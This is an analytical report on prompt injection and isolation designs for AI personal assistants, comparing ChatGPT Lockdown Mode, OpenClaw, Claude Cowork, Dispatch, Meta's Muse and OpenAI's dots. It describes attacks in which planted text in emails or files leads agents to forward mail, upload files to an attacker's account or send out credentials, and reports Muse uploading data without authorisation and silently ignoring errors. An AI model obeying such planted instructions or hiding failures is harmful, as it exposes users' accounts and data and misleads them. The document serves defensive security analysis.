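Real attempts aren't independent. Opus 4.7's measured rate after 100 attempts was 5–6%, well below the 9.5% expected from independent attempts, even though the attackers could learn from each failure. One likely reason is that the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios, and the model resists nearly every version of the attack in the others. The 63% figure for 1,000 attempts is therefore probably too high for a real model.

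However, an attacker can test emails without sending them to the victim. Anyone can subscribe to the same assistant, connect it to their own mailbox, and rewrite an email until it works, then send the finished version to as many people as they like. The success rate after many attempts is therefore a better guide to the danger from a patient attacker than the rate for a single attempt. Ordinary spam, which nobody has tested against the model, is a smaller threat.

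The results also depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without additional safeguards. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do better, but a good score in coding is weak evidence about an assistant that navigates websites.

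There is also less evidence about other companies' models. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for four kinds of use, most of them tested with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score in its document for GPT-5.5, for known attacks arriving through connected services, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

Scores against known attacks are a poor guide to how well a defence will stop attackers who adapt. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injection and related attacks in October 2025. Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The researchers raised the rate above 90% for most of them by revising the attacks automatically, and human participants in a prize competition got past all 12.

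Anthropic concludes that defences in the model aren't enough on their own. It says that better training has made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do has grown with agents' access. Something similar may happen with personal assistants, since people who see an assistant handle their mail safely will be more willing to connect their bank account.

The second premise is therefore weaker than it was when Willison described the trifecta. A person whose mailbox holds little of value could now reasonably let a well-tested assistant read strangers' mail and send replies, but this would be reckless for a lawyer or a company director, whose mail is worth an attacker's time. Fowler wrote in February 2026 that he had heard of no major breach caused by agents handling email. He added that some very senior people were using such agents, and that attackers might not have started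 trying yet.

### What an assistant can do without sending

Much of the work in email is reading and writing, which an assistant can do without sending anything. It can find the messages that need an answer today, summarise a long discussion and draft the replies. If that is most of what people want, they lose little by cutting off the assistant's outside contact.

Fowler describes an assistant that one person built along these lines. The agent runs in a closed environment with read-only access to the mail and no internet connection. It writes draft replies and other proposed actions to a text file, which the person reviews. The file is plain text because HTML, the format of web pages and most email, could hide instructions from the reader. Fowler considers this agent much safer than one with full use of the mailbox, because it has only two parts of the trifecta, but also far less capable.

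Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the isolated environment needs one opening to the company that provides it. The display has to be as restricted as the network, because an assistant that can show images or clickable links can still leak data. If the assistant saves drafts in the mail account, it needs permission to write to the account, and a mail service may not offer a permission that covers only drafts. Saving drafts in the text file avoids this, but the user then has to do some copying and pasting.

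A read-only assistant can also mislead its user. A planted instruction might make it leave an urgent warning out of a summary, or describe a fraudulent invoice as routine. Meta's Rule of Two isn't meant to prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta classes as a less serious consequence of injection. But it becomes serious if the user pays the invoice, and no restriction on the assistant's own actions would have stopped the payment, because the user carries out that last step of the attack.

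A draft-only assistant is almost as useful as one that can act alone when the task is a letter the user would have read over anyway, but it is far less useful when timing matters. If a flight is cancelled at two in the morning, the assistant can find the last seat on the next plane and prepare the booking, but someone else may buy the seat before the user wakes up. The assistant may also save little time on small, repetitive jobs, since checking forty one-line replies can take nearly as long as writing them. A user who approves them all without reading loses the protection that review provides, a risk Meta also warns about.

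So the third premise is true of errands but not of everything people do with an assistant. People who want help with reading and writing lose little by using a confined assistant, but those who want to hand off a task entirely lose more.

### Removing a property for part of the errand

An agent may not need all three properties at the same moment, so isolation may not have to remove one for good, although the fourth premise seems to imply that it does. Meta says an agent can safely move between configurations within one session, provided that an attack can never get from untrusted input through private data to an outside effect. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to anything sensitive. It then makes a one-way switch, losing the ability to communicate and gaining access to internal systems.

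An assistant could begin the flight errand by searching public fares with no access to the user's accounts. It would then lose its web connection before opening the calendar to see which flight fits. A web page might have planted an instruction during the search, but the assistant would no longer have any way to send the calendar's contents out. The opposite order would not work, because once the assistant has read the calendar, the appointments remain in the text the model works from and would still be there when it went online.

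After the switch, the assistant can recommend a flight but can't buy the ticket. To buy it, the assistant needs either the user's approval or a new session that receives only the chosen flight and the payment details. The new session is safe only if it receives nothing else, because a sentence copied from a web page could contain the attacker's instruction. Other designs let one session keep all three properties but restrict how it may combine them, either by setting a budget for the session or by tracking where each piece of data came from.

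### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode shows what removing outside contact involves in a widely used product. OpenAI announced it for businesses, schools and healthcare organisations in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intended it for a small group at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and said most people didn't need it.

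Lockdown Mode doesn't try to recognise malicious instructions. It blocks the requests that could carry data to an attacker, using fixed restrictions that don't depend on the model's judgement. The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the features it turns off or limits:

- Web browsing shows only cached pages, so results may be old or missing.
- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web, although it can still generate them.
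- Deep research, which writes long reports from many sources, doesn't work.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, doesn't work.
- Users can't let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and programming, connect to the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, although it can work on files that the user uploads.

On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and stops connected apps from making changes, where these conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's shopping agents and its connection to the user's finances are unavailable. Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing work as before.

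Administrators of organisation-managed workspaces choose which apps remain available, and OpenAI's advice to them connects the third conditions of the trifecta and the Rule of Two. OpenAI tells them to consider who could see the effect of each change an app makes. A change that an attacker might see is a possible leak, so OpenAI advises against allowing it even in a trusted app. A change visible only to people the user trusts carries less risk, though OpenAI still recommends caution. By this test, editing a private note only changes state. Editing a public web page is also a way to communicate, as was the pull request that exposed private data in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

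OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction hidden in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong, and that data may still leak through enabled apps or undiscovered techniques. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found a flaw in Lockdown Mode and that OpenAI has since fixed it.

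Commentators disagree about how much Lockdown Mode reduces ChatGPT's usefulness. Willison (2026) approved of the mode and argued that outside contact is by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. In *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, The Next Web judged that the mode removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful.

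Both judgements are reasonable because they concern different uses of the same product. Lockdown Mode barely affects someone who uses ChatGPT to think through a contract or rewrite a report, but it removes the features needed to run errands. With the mode on, the traveller with the cancelled flight could upload the airline's email, ask what the airline is offering and get a draft message to the colleague, but ChatGPT couldn't check current fares or book a seat. OpenAI lets users on personal accounts turn the mode off for a single chat, and a traveller in a hurry would have a strong reason to do so.

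## Running the assistant on the user's own machines

Lockdown Mode restricts an assistant that runs on OpenAI's servers. Many people prefer to install an assistant on a computer they control, and some buy a computer for the purpose. How much this protects them depends on which parts of the assistant are on that computer.

### What "local" can mean

"Where the assistant runs" can refer to four places:

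- where the model computes, which for most assistants is a data centre used by the model's provider;
- where the agent's loop runs, that is, the software around the model;
- where the tools execute, since a command that deletes a file deletes it on the machine where the command runs;
- where data and credentials are stored. The mail itself is usually on the mail service's servers, while the token that opens it may be in a file on the user's disk.

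A "local" assistant usually runs its loop and tools on the user's computer, but its model runs elsewhere. When the assistant reads the airline's cancellation notice, the laptop fetches the message from the mail service and sends the text to the model's provider. People who run the model on their own hardware avoid sharing their mail with a model provider, but they are still open to prompt injection because the model still processes email from strangers.

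A hijacked assistant can damage files on the machine where its tools run, but it can use a credential wherever they run. The local options therefore differ widely in which files they protect and much less in how well they protect accounts.

### From the user's own login to a separate computer

The simplest option is to run the assistant under the user's account, like any other program. The operating system then lets it open nearly everything the user can, including the browser's saved logins. Even if a traveller has connected only a mailbox and a calendar, a hijacked assistant could also use a work account or an online shop where the browser is still signed in.

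Running the assistant under a second login on the same computer keeps it out of the user's private files, because operating systems separate the files of different users. The assistant also starts without the user's browser sessions, so the user has to sign in to the airline and connect the mailbox under the new login before it can rebook the flight.

An operating-system sandbox is a set of rules that the system enforces on one program and any programs it starts. Anthropic added one to Claude Code, using Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files, can write only in its project folder, and has no network access by default. Approval requests fell by 84% because the agent could do routine work without asking. Since the agent can still read many files, the main protection against data theft is the lack of network access. But an assistant that rebooks flights needs network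 access, at least to the mail service and the airline.

A program outside Claude Code's sandbox also decides whether to apply the sandbox's rules to each command, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command run without them. A sandbox gives no protection before it starts. By January 2026, Anthropic had received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's files before the user had decided whether to trust the project. In the simplest case, the project's settings could start a program. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision.

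An assistant in a local virtual machine can open only the folders that the user shares with it. Docker (2026) describes running OpenClaw this way, with its network traffic passing through a filter. The filter can block unlisted sites. It also adds the model provider's API key to outgoing requests, so the assistant never holds the key and can't leak it.

The last option is a separate computer. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, says people ran OpenClaw on old laptops, tiny Raspberry Pis, Mac Minis that many seem to have bought for it, and rented cloud servers, some for as little as $5. A hijacked assistant on such a machine can't open the tax returns on the user's main computer unless the two computers share folders. A spare computer at home may still be able to contact other devices on the same network.

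The table applies each option to the cancelled flight, after the stranger's email has hijacked the assistant.

| Where the assistant runs | Files it can reach | Accounts it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| User's own login | Nearly all the user's files | Mail, calendar and card, plus every site where the browser is signed in |
| Separate login | Its own files and any shared folders | Mail, calendar and card, plus sites signed in under that login |
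| Operating-system sandbox | Often most files for reading, one folder for writing | Mail, calendar and card, through whichever sites the rules allow |
| Local virtual machine | Folders the user shares | Mail, calendar and card |
| Spare computer or rented server | Files on that machine | Mail, calendar and card |

Moving the assistant out of the user's own login improves account security the most, because it removes access to accounts the user never meant to connect. Stronger options, such as a spare computer, protect files better, but the assistant still needs the mailbox to rebook the flight, so the user reconnects the mailbox. The assistant can then forward the user's private messages as easily as it could from the laptop. Cruz makes the same point about OpenClaw, writing that anyone who takes over the assistant also takes over every service connected to it.

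### OpenClaw's defaults and trust model

OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's mail, is a well-documented case of broad local access. The developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and it became OpenClaw by the end of that week. People install the open-source software, connect it to a model provider, and send it requests through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

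OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a central program, the gateway, that holds the credentials, settings and chat connections and passes on requests to use tools. By default, commands run on the gateway's computer without a sandbox or the user's approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

The default is designed for the setup the developers support, in which each gateway serves one person or one team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent can have it do anything its tools allow. An agent outside a sandbox can also read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway. The developers tell people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways, ideally under separate logins or on separate computers.

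The developers advise users to decide first who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. They say most failures happen because someone messaged the assistant and it did what that person asked.

This ordering suits an assistant that strangers try to message directly. In the flight example, the assistant instead finds the stranger's planted text in the inbox, so restricting who may message the assistant doesn't help. Protection then depends on limiting where the assistant can act, and OpenClaw imposes few such limits by default.

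The default also affects which flaws the project's developers agree to fix. They close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack bypasses a policy, a login check or a sandbox. If the user has never turned the sandbox on, an email that makes the assistant run a harmful command may not bypass any of these.

Users who turn on OpenClaw's sandbox get fairly strict isolation. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes running the tools in a container, a closed-off environment that shares the host's operating-system kernel. By default, the container has its own workspace and no network access. OpenClaw refuses to share folders that commonly hold credentials. The developers say the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", and users can exempt particular tools from it. One setting sandboxes every conversation except the main one, where most of a single user's work may happen.

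The gateway stays outside the container, along with its credentials and chat connections. A hijacked assistant inside the container can't search the user's documents, but it may still be able to send messages through the gateway. A mail program inside the container, however, can't contact the mail service until the user gives the container network access.

### Installations open to the internet

In early 2026, anyone online could reach many OpenClaw gateways. But Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that OpenClaw on an ordinary computer accepted connections only from that computer unless the user changed the setting, and that its documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote use.

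According to Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, people changed it because they wanted to use their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a server and opened the gateway to the internet. OpenClaw blocked these connections at first, but its error message included the name of the setting that would relax the check. Other users put a relay program in front of the gateway, which made outside connections look local. A private network would have been safer but more work to set up.

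Several companies counted the results.

| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | Installations found |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard, later count | By 12 February | More than 135,000 |
| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact figure for SecurityScorecard's earlier count. Constantinescu (2026) reports the later one in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The March figure comes from longform.social, a weaker source.

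The counts don't form a trend, because the companies measured different things. Bitsight counted every distinct installation it saw in daily scans, including ones that had since disappeared. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at only 28,663 internet addresses. None of the figures can be turned into a share of all users, because nobody knows how many people ran OpenClaw safely at home.

Censys reported that most of the installations it saw still required a token, so finding one was not always enough to get into it. But Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a one-letter token, which makes the requirement less helpful than it might be. Older versions could run with no password. The developers removed that mode in the first version named OpenClaw, but people kept installing the older versions.

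Some installations had flaws that would let an attacker run commands without the password. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% of installations were vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine, covering the same company's research, gives 63%. SecurityScorecard updated its results every 15 minutes, which may explain some of the difference. Even the lower figure would be about 14,000 of the 40,214 installations.

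An attacker who takes over a gateway doesn't need to trick the model. SecurityScorecard points out that the attacker inherits whatever access the agent already has, and that misuse can look like the agent's normal work. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy gateway and saw the first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the model and directly targeted the gateway's controls.

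### What OpenClaw changed

By November 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* described the defaults as conservative. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message until the user approves the sender. The container version is an exception, because it accepts outside connections by default and relies on the user to set up a login check.

In a plan from May 2026, OpenClaw's developers described a shared library that stops code from accidentally writing outside its folder, and a way to send network traffic through a filter the user controls. They acknowledged that a plugin allowed to run arbitrary commands can ignore the library, and that some kinds of traffic can bypass the filter. They also reported that users who saw too many approval requests turned the requests off within minutes.

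Plugins are a separate risk because they are other people's code running on the user's machine. The OpenClaw project now scans the plugins in its marketplace, but the scanner makes many mistakes. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose plugins the scanner had wrongly flagged.

OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release comes closer to least privilege. It lets each session have read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, and only an administrator can choose full access. But existing sessions with no mode set keep their old permissions, as existing projects did when GitHub made its tokens read-only.

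OpenClaw has since become a non-profit foundation, and it reports on its blog that the security company Trail of Bits has audited the code. According to the documentation from September 2026, the sandbox was still off by default.

### How Claude Cowork confines its agent

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Cowork, which has used a virtual machine from the start. Anthropic describes how the original version worked:

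1. The computer starts a virtual machine with its own Linux system, using the virtualisation software built into macOS or Windows.
2. The user picks a workspace folder. Cowork mounts it, which means making it available inside the virtual machine, along with Claude's own settings folder. The agent can't see any other file on the computer.
3. The user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for that session only, which Anthropic can revoke separately.
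4. Network requests pass through a filter with a list of approved destinations.

A folder can have one of three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. A traveller could share a folder of travel documents in the third mode, so that the assistant can save the new itinerary but can't delete the passport scan. It could presumably still overwrite the scan. Shared folders can also contain links, small files that point to other places on the disk. A link might lead outside the folder, so Anthropic's Cowork has to follow it to its real destination before checking whether the agent may open it.

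At first the agent's loop ran inside the virtual machine too. Anthropic saw an advantage in this, because no program outside could grant the agent an exception, as one can in Claude Code. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the computer itself and kept running code inside the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the code can use. That is reasonable for code, but the virtual machine no longer contains the whole agent.

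Anthropic also moved the local connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to connect to programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs. In a company, administrators decide which ones to allow.

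A local connector can therefore have far more access than the agent's own code. OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a flaw in the extensions for Claude's desktop app. The extensions had access to the whole system, so an instruction in a calendar event could lead Claude to run commands on the computer. According to the summary, Anthropic declined to fix the flaw.

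Anthropic says that a compromised agent can reach only the workspace folder "until the user adds connectors". Rebooking the flight requires at least mail and calendar connectors, and the virtual machine does not control how the agent uses those accounts.

Companies also found that the virtual machine hides the agent's activity from security software, which many of them run to watch the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. The software can detect only a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. These companies may have to give up some oversight to get the isolation.

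### The leak through an approved destination

An outside researcher showed that Cowork could leak a user's files even while its virtual machine was working as designed. Cowork can't run without contacting the model, so its list of approved destinations included Anthropic's own service, which also stores files for anyone with an account. A file with hidden instructions, placed in the shared folder, could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

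Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of places that were safe to contact. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second filter, inside the virtual machine, which lets a request through to Anthropic only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine. This blocks requests that carry an attacker's key. Anthropic's servers couldn't have made this check, because a request from Cowork looks the same to them as one from any other customer's program.

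The same lesson applies to the flight errand, but the fix doesn't work there. The assistant must be able to contact the mail service, which will send a message to any address. In Cowork's leak, the bad request was identifiable because it used the attacker's key. A hijacked assistant forwards private messages using the user's own mailbox and token, just as it does when it writes to the colleague. A filter would have to check the recipient and the contents to tell the two messages apart.

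Anthropic also noticed that the failure was in the filter it had built itself, not in the virtualisation software, which had withstood years of attacks on other products.

### When the instruction seems to come from the user

Sandboxes and virtual machines limit what an agent can do after it accepts an instruction. In two cases involving Claude, instructions appeared to come from the user.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, an emailed prompt led Claude Code to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate, but it does show that the prompt's success wasn't due to chance. Anthropic's defences in the model check for instructions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the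 same.

Only limits on the agent's environment would have helped, either a network rule that blocked the outgoing request or a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files by default, so protection would have depended on the network rule. After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that other agents read the chat. They added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

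The other case is a flaw in Dispatch, a Cowork feature that lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude on their computer. Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* in November 2026 that Dispatch also accepted instructions from any browser signed in to Claude's website. A browser extension with control over that site could give Claude instructions as if it were the user. Approval requests appeared on the same page, so the extension could answer them too.

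In Weizman's test, Claude installed a package that opened the Calculator app on the computer itself, so the command must have run outside Cowork's virtual machine. The browser and Claude were on the same computer. Weizman says the flaw could also reach any other computer signed in to the same account, such as an office laptop, but this is untested. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the researchers know of no real attacks.

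Weizman blames the assumption that a signed-in web session proves the user wants a command to run. The extension could not have reached the approval request if it had appeared in the desktop app on the computer that would run the command. The researchers recommend that users turn off Dispatch between devices if they don't need it, and check the permissions of browser extensions as carefully as those of any other software.

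The researchers reported the flaw on 14 May. By their account, Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later and said it had already found the problem itself. In October, they say, Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. On 6 November, The Hacker News found that, according to the help page, existing users on some plans could still keep the feature "for now". Weizman says two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, are open to the same attack, but he has not yet published a test of either.

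## Running the assistant in the provider's cloud

The flaw in Dispatch let a browser extension run commands on the user's computer because Claude worked there. A company can avoid this by running the assistant on its own servers, which the user reaches through a website or an app. The assistant can then work while the user's laptop is closed, so if an airline cancels a flight at two in the morning, it could start looking for a new one immediately. How much of the user's data this exposes depends largely on what the company keeps on the server after a task ends.

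### A container for each session

On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic uses gVisor, a program that itself handles most of the code's requests to the operating system, so the code has little direct contact with the server's kernel. Each session has its own files, which disappear when the session ends. The code can't open files on the user's computer.

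Suppose the traveller with the cancelled flight uploads the airline's notice and an old itinerary, and a hidden instruction makes Claude delete both. The traveller loses the uploaded copies but still has the originals. Anthropic describes the potential damage as minimal, but accepts that Claude can also do less in the cloud, because it has no lasting workspace and can't use the files on the user's computer.

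Like a local sandbox, the container does not limit what Claude does in accounts the user has linked through connectors. If Claude sends an email, the recipient still has it after the session's files are deleted.

Many of the connectors run on other companies' servers. Anthropic points out that people can inspect a tool installed on their own computer and stay on one version of it, whereas a remote tool's operator can change it at any time after the user approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises people to try any others on fake data first.

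A provider that runs many customers' code also has to keep the customers apart, which isn't a concern for someone running an assistant on a spare laptop. Most of Anthropic's security work before launch was on network settings, logins between its internal services, and the software that manages the containers.

### A cloud computer that persists

Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can send email, book travel and make purchases, on 8 September 2026. Each user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser, storage and enough computing power to run several agents at once. The workspace persists between sessions. The virtual machine holds the user's files and the credentials for every service the user has connected, which might include a mailbox, a car and an Instagram account.

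*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) is Meta's own account of the design. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended in their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". The designers therefore assumed that an attacker might control the agent, and put the parts that protect the user where the agent can't change them.

The agent works in an inner cell, a container inside the virtual machine. The cell has its own copy of Linux and contains the software that runs the agent's loop, the agent's tools and the user's working files. The agent can have administrator rights in the cell, but it counts as an unprivileged user in the rest of the virtual machine. Sheasha calls the arrangement "two isolated security domains on one box".

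A serious flaw in the shared kernel could let a hijacked agent escape the cell. Meta reduces this risk by blocking some requests that programs in the cell can make to the kernel. An agent that escaped could probably reach the user's credentials, but it would still be inside a virtual machine that serves only one person.

Meta runs its safety services outside the cell. One of them uses separate models and classifiers to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. Checking at this point, as well as in the logs afterwards, is useful because, as Anthropic explains, once a planted instruction has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

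The real credentials are also outside the cell, in a separate store within the virtual machine, according to Columbus (2026) in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*. The agent never holds them. It works with a substitute, which a program called Sentinel replaces with the real token when a request leaves the virtual machine.

If the stranger's email leads Muse to reveal its login for the traveller's mailbox, the stranger gets a string that the mail service won't accept. This prevents an attacker from stealing the credential and using it later. Muse itself can still misuse the mailbox, because Sentinel adds the real token to any request it approves, including one that an attacker has planted.

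Sentinel must then approve connector actions and network access, and Sheasha says the agent can't override it. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel first looks for an existing policy that allows the action. If it finds none, it notifies the user and asks for approval. The request doesn't pass through the model, so a hijacked agent can't reword "forward 400 messages to an unknown address" as "finish rebooking your flight".

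Muse has all three properties in Meta's own Rule of Two, so it needs a check of this kind. But an existing policy can let an attack through. If the traveller has allowed Muse to email only one colleague, a request to email a stranger doesn't match the policy, and Sentinel should prompt the traveller. If the policy allows Muse to send any email, that request matches it just as a genuine one does.

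Sheasha writes that "Muse can and will still make mistakes", though Meta expects fewer of them and less damage from each. Meta pays outside researchers who report flaws, with rewards of up to $300,000 for the most serious. The reward for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user is up to $130,000, which suggests Meta considers such an attack difficult but possible.

A persistent workspace, like a lasting memory, also keeps any instruction an attacker plants in it. Discarding a container removes such an instruction from the container's files. Sheasha says Muse builds its own tools and edits itself, so a planted instruction could remain in many places.

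### Failures in Muse's internal tests

Press reports at the launch described failures in Meta's internal testing. *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse uploaded data without authorisation and gained access to a child's private photos in iCloud, Apple's online storage. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, prompt injection sometimes got past the guardrails. Forkast adds that Muse stalled, stopped refreshing pages after 15 minutes and silently ignored errors.

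These accounts are second-hand and don't establish how often the failures happened or whether Meta had fixed them by the launch. Still, they fit Sheasha's remark about the inboxes. The report about the photos is the most relevant to least privilege. If a parent has connected a whole photo library, the virtual machine can't identify the pictures the parent would have wanted to leave out.

The ignored errors could also hurt someone who uses the assistant to work while they sleep, which is why people want one in the cloud. A traveller who wakes up to no messages might assume that Muse has booked the new flight.

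### The flaw in Muse's Mac app

On 17 September Meta released a version of Muse for the Mac. With the user's permission, the app can read the Mac's files, messages, notes and calendar, and it keeps running after the user closes its window. This restores some of the access the agent lost when it moved to the cloud.

Four days later, Patrick Wardle, founder of the Objective-See Foundation and formerly of the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in the app. According to Columbus, the app had an undocumented setting that controlled where it sent speech for transcription. Any program running under the user's login could change this setting and capture the token that the app used to prove its identity to Muse. Anyone with the token could control the agent.

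In Wardle's demonstration, the hijacked Muse session obtained the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and started a Bluetooth scan on the phone. The malicious program needed no special permission from macOS. It could use the permissions the user had already given Muse, as Gonzales (2026) also reports in *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users*.

Meta removed the setting from the released app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. David Singleton, a vice president at Meta, said the flaw did not let anyone attack a Mac remotely, because the malicious program had to be running on it already. Wardle replied that an attacker could get the program running by tricking a person into pasting in a command.

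Singleton's description is accurate but understates the flaw. Malware on a Mac can usually do a lot of damage there, but it can't usually locate the owner's phone or send instructions to an assistant that holds the logins for the owner's mailbox and online shops. When an assistant is linked to several devices and accounts, an attacker who breaks into the least secure one can use it to reach the others.

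The attack didn't defeat the inner cell or the credential store. Meta built those to contain an agent that had accepted a stranger's instructions, but these instructions arrived with the user's own token. Dispatch had the same weakness. In both cases, the provider needed better evidence that the user had sent the request.

### Dots and saved passwords

OpenAI's assistants, called dots, also run in the cloud. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026. On 2 December, it opened them to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, one of its cheaper plans, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

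OpenAI wants dots to find work for themselves. In one of its examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Least privilege is harder to apply here than it was for the cancelled flight, where software could try to work out the permissions from the traveller's request. A dot that looks for savings nobody has asked about needs access to receipts before the task exists.

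According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and a protected workspace, and works across the apps the user connects. Users can write Custom Rules about what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before the dot acts.

Dots also have a browser on OpenAI's servers, so they can use websites for which there is no connector. Since 2 December they have been able to sign in to some of these sites with the user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) sets out the procedure from OpenAI's help pages:

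1. The dot asks to sign in to a website.
2. The user picks a saved login, checks the website's address and approves. The login can come from OpenAI's own password manager, from 1Password or from the manager on the user's phone.
3. The dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or the user clears the browser's cookies.

OpenAI says the model doesn't see passwords that come from 1Password or that the user types into the sign-in form. This promise doesn't cover passwords that people paste into the chat or put in a document.

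Hiding the password has the same limit as Muse's substitute credentials, because an attacker who controls the dot doesn't need the password. One approval covers everything the dot does on the site until the session ends. If the traveller approves a login to the airline on Monday and the dot reads the stranger's email on Thursday, the dot may still be able to change bookings.

To limit this, OpenAI lets users have the dot ask before it opens each new website, whether by default or by choice, and advises against the setting that always allows access. It also designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, users have to take over and do it themselves.

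The handover is a stricter rule than asking for approval, because with a handover nobody can approve a bank transfer without looking at the bank's page. It would stop a hijacked dot from using a reset link to set a new password, but not from forwarding the link to someone who could. A rule that the dot must ask before booking protects the user from an attacker only if software outside the model enforces it, since a hijacked model might not ask.

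OpenAI says its defences against hidden instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". Cleaning up after an attack would also be hard. The user can see what the dot has done in an Activity view, and can pause or delete the dot, but OpenAI's help pages say that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". A user who suspected that an email had planted a false instruction in the dot's memory could not look for it. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but does not delete the memories the dot already has.

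### What the user gives up

An assistant running in the provider's cloud can't access the tax returns, browser sessions and other programs on the user's computer unless an app there gives it access. Cloud hosting also makes specialists responsible for maintenance. Many OpenClaw users kept running old versions, whereas a provider can fix its own servers without waiting for millions of customers to install an update.

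In exchange, the provider can read much more. Meta's policies forbid its staff to look inside a user's virtual machine, but SiliconANGLE reports Singleton as saying that they technically could. A policy offers no protection if a dishonest employee ignores it, a court orders the company to hand over data, or the company changes the policy. Chen notes that Meta launched Muse weeks after settling a privacy lawsuit for a reported $18 billion.

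An assistant running on the user's own computer usually sends the model's provider only the text it reads for each task. A persistent cloud computer also holds files the assistant has not used for any task, along with credentials for the rest of the user's accounts. For example, an assistant on a laptop might send the provider the text of a dozen emails while rebooking the flight, whereas with Muse, Meta has the technical means to access the whole mailbox at any time.

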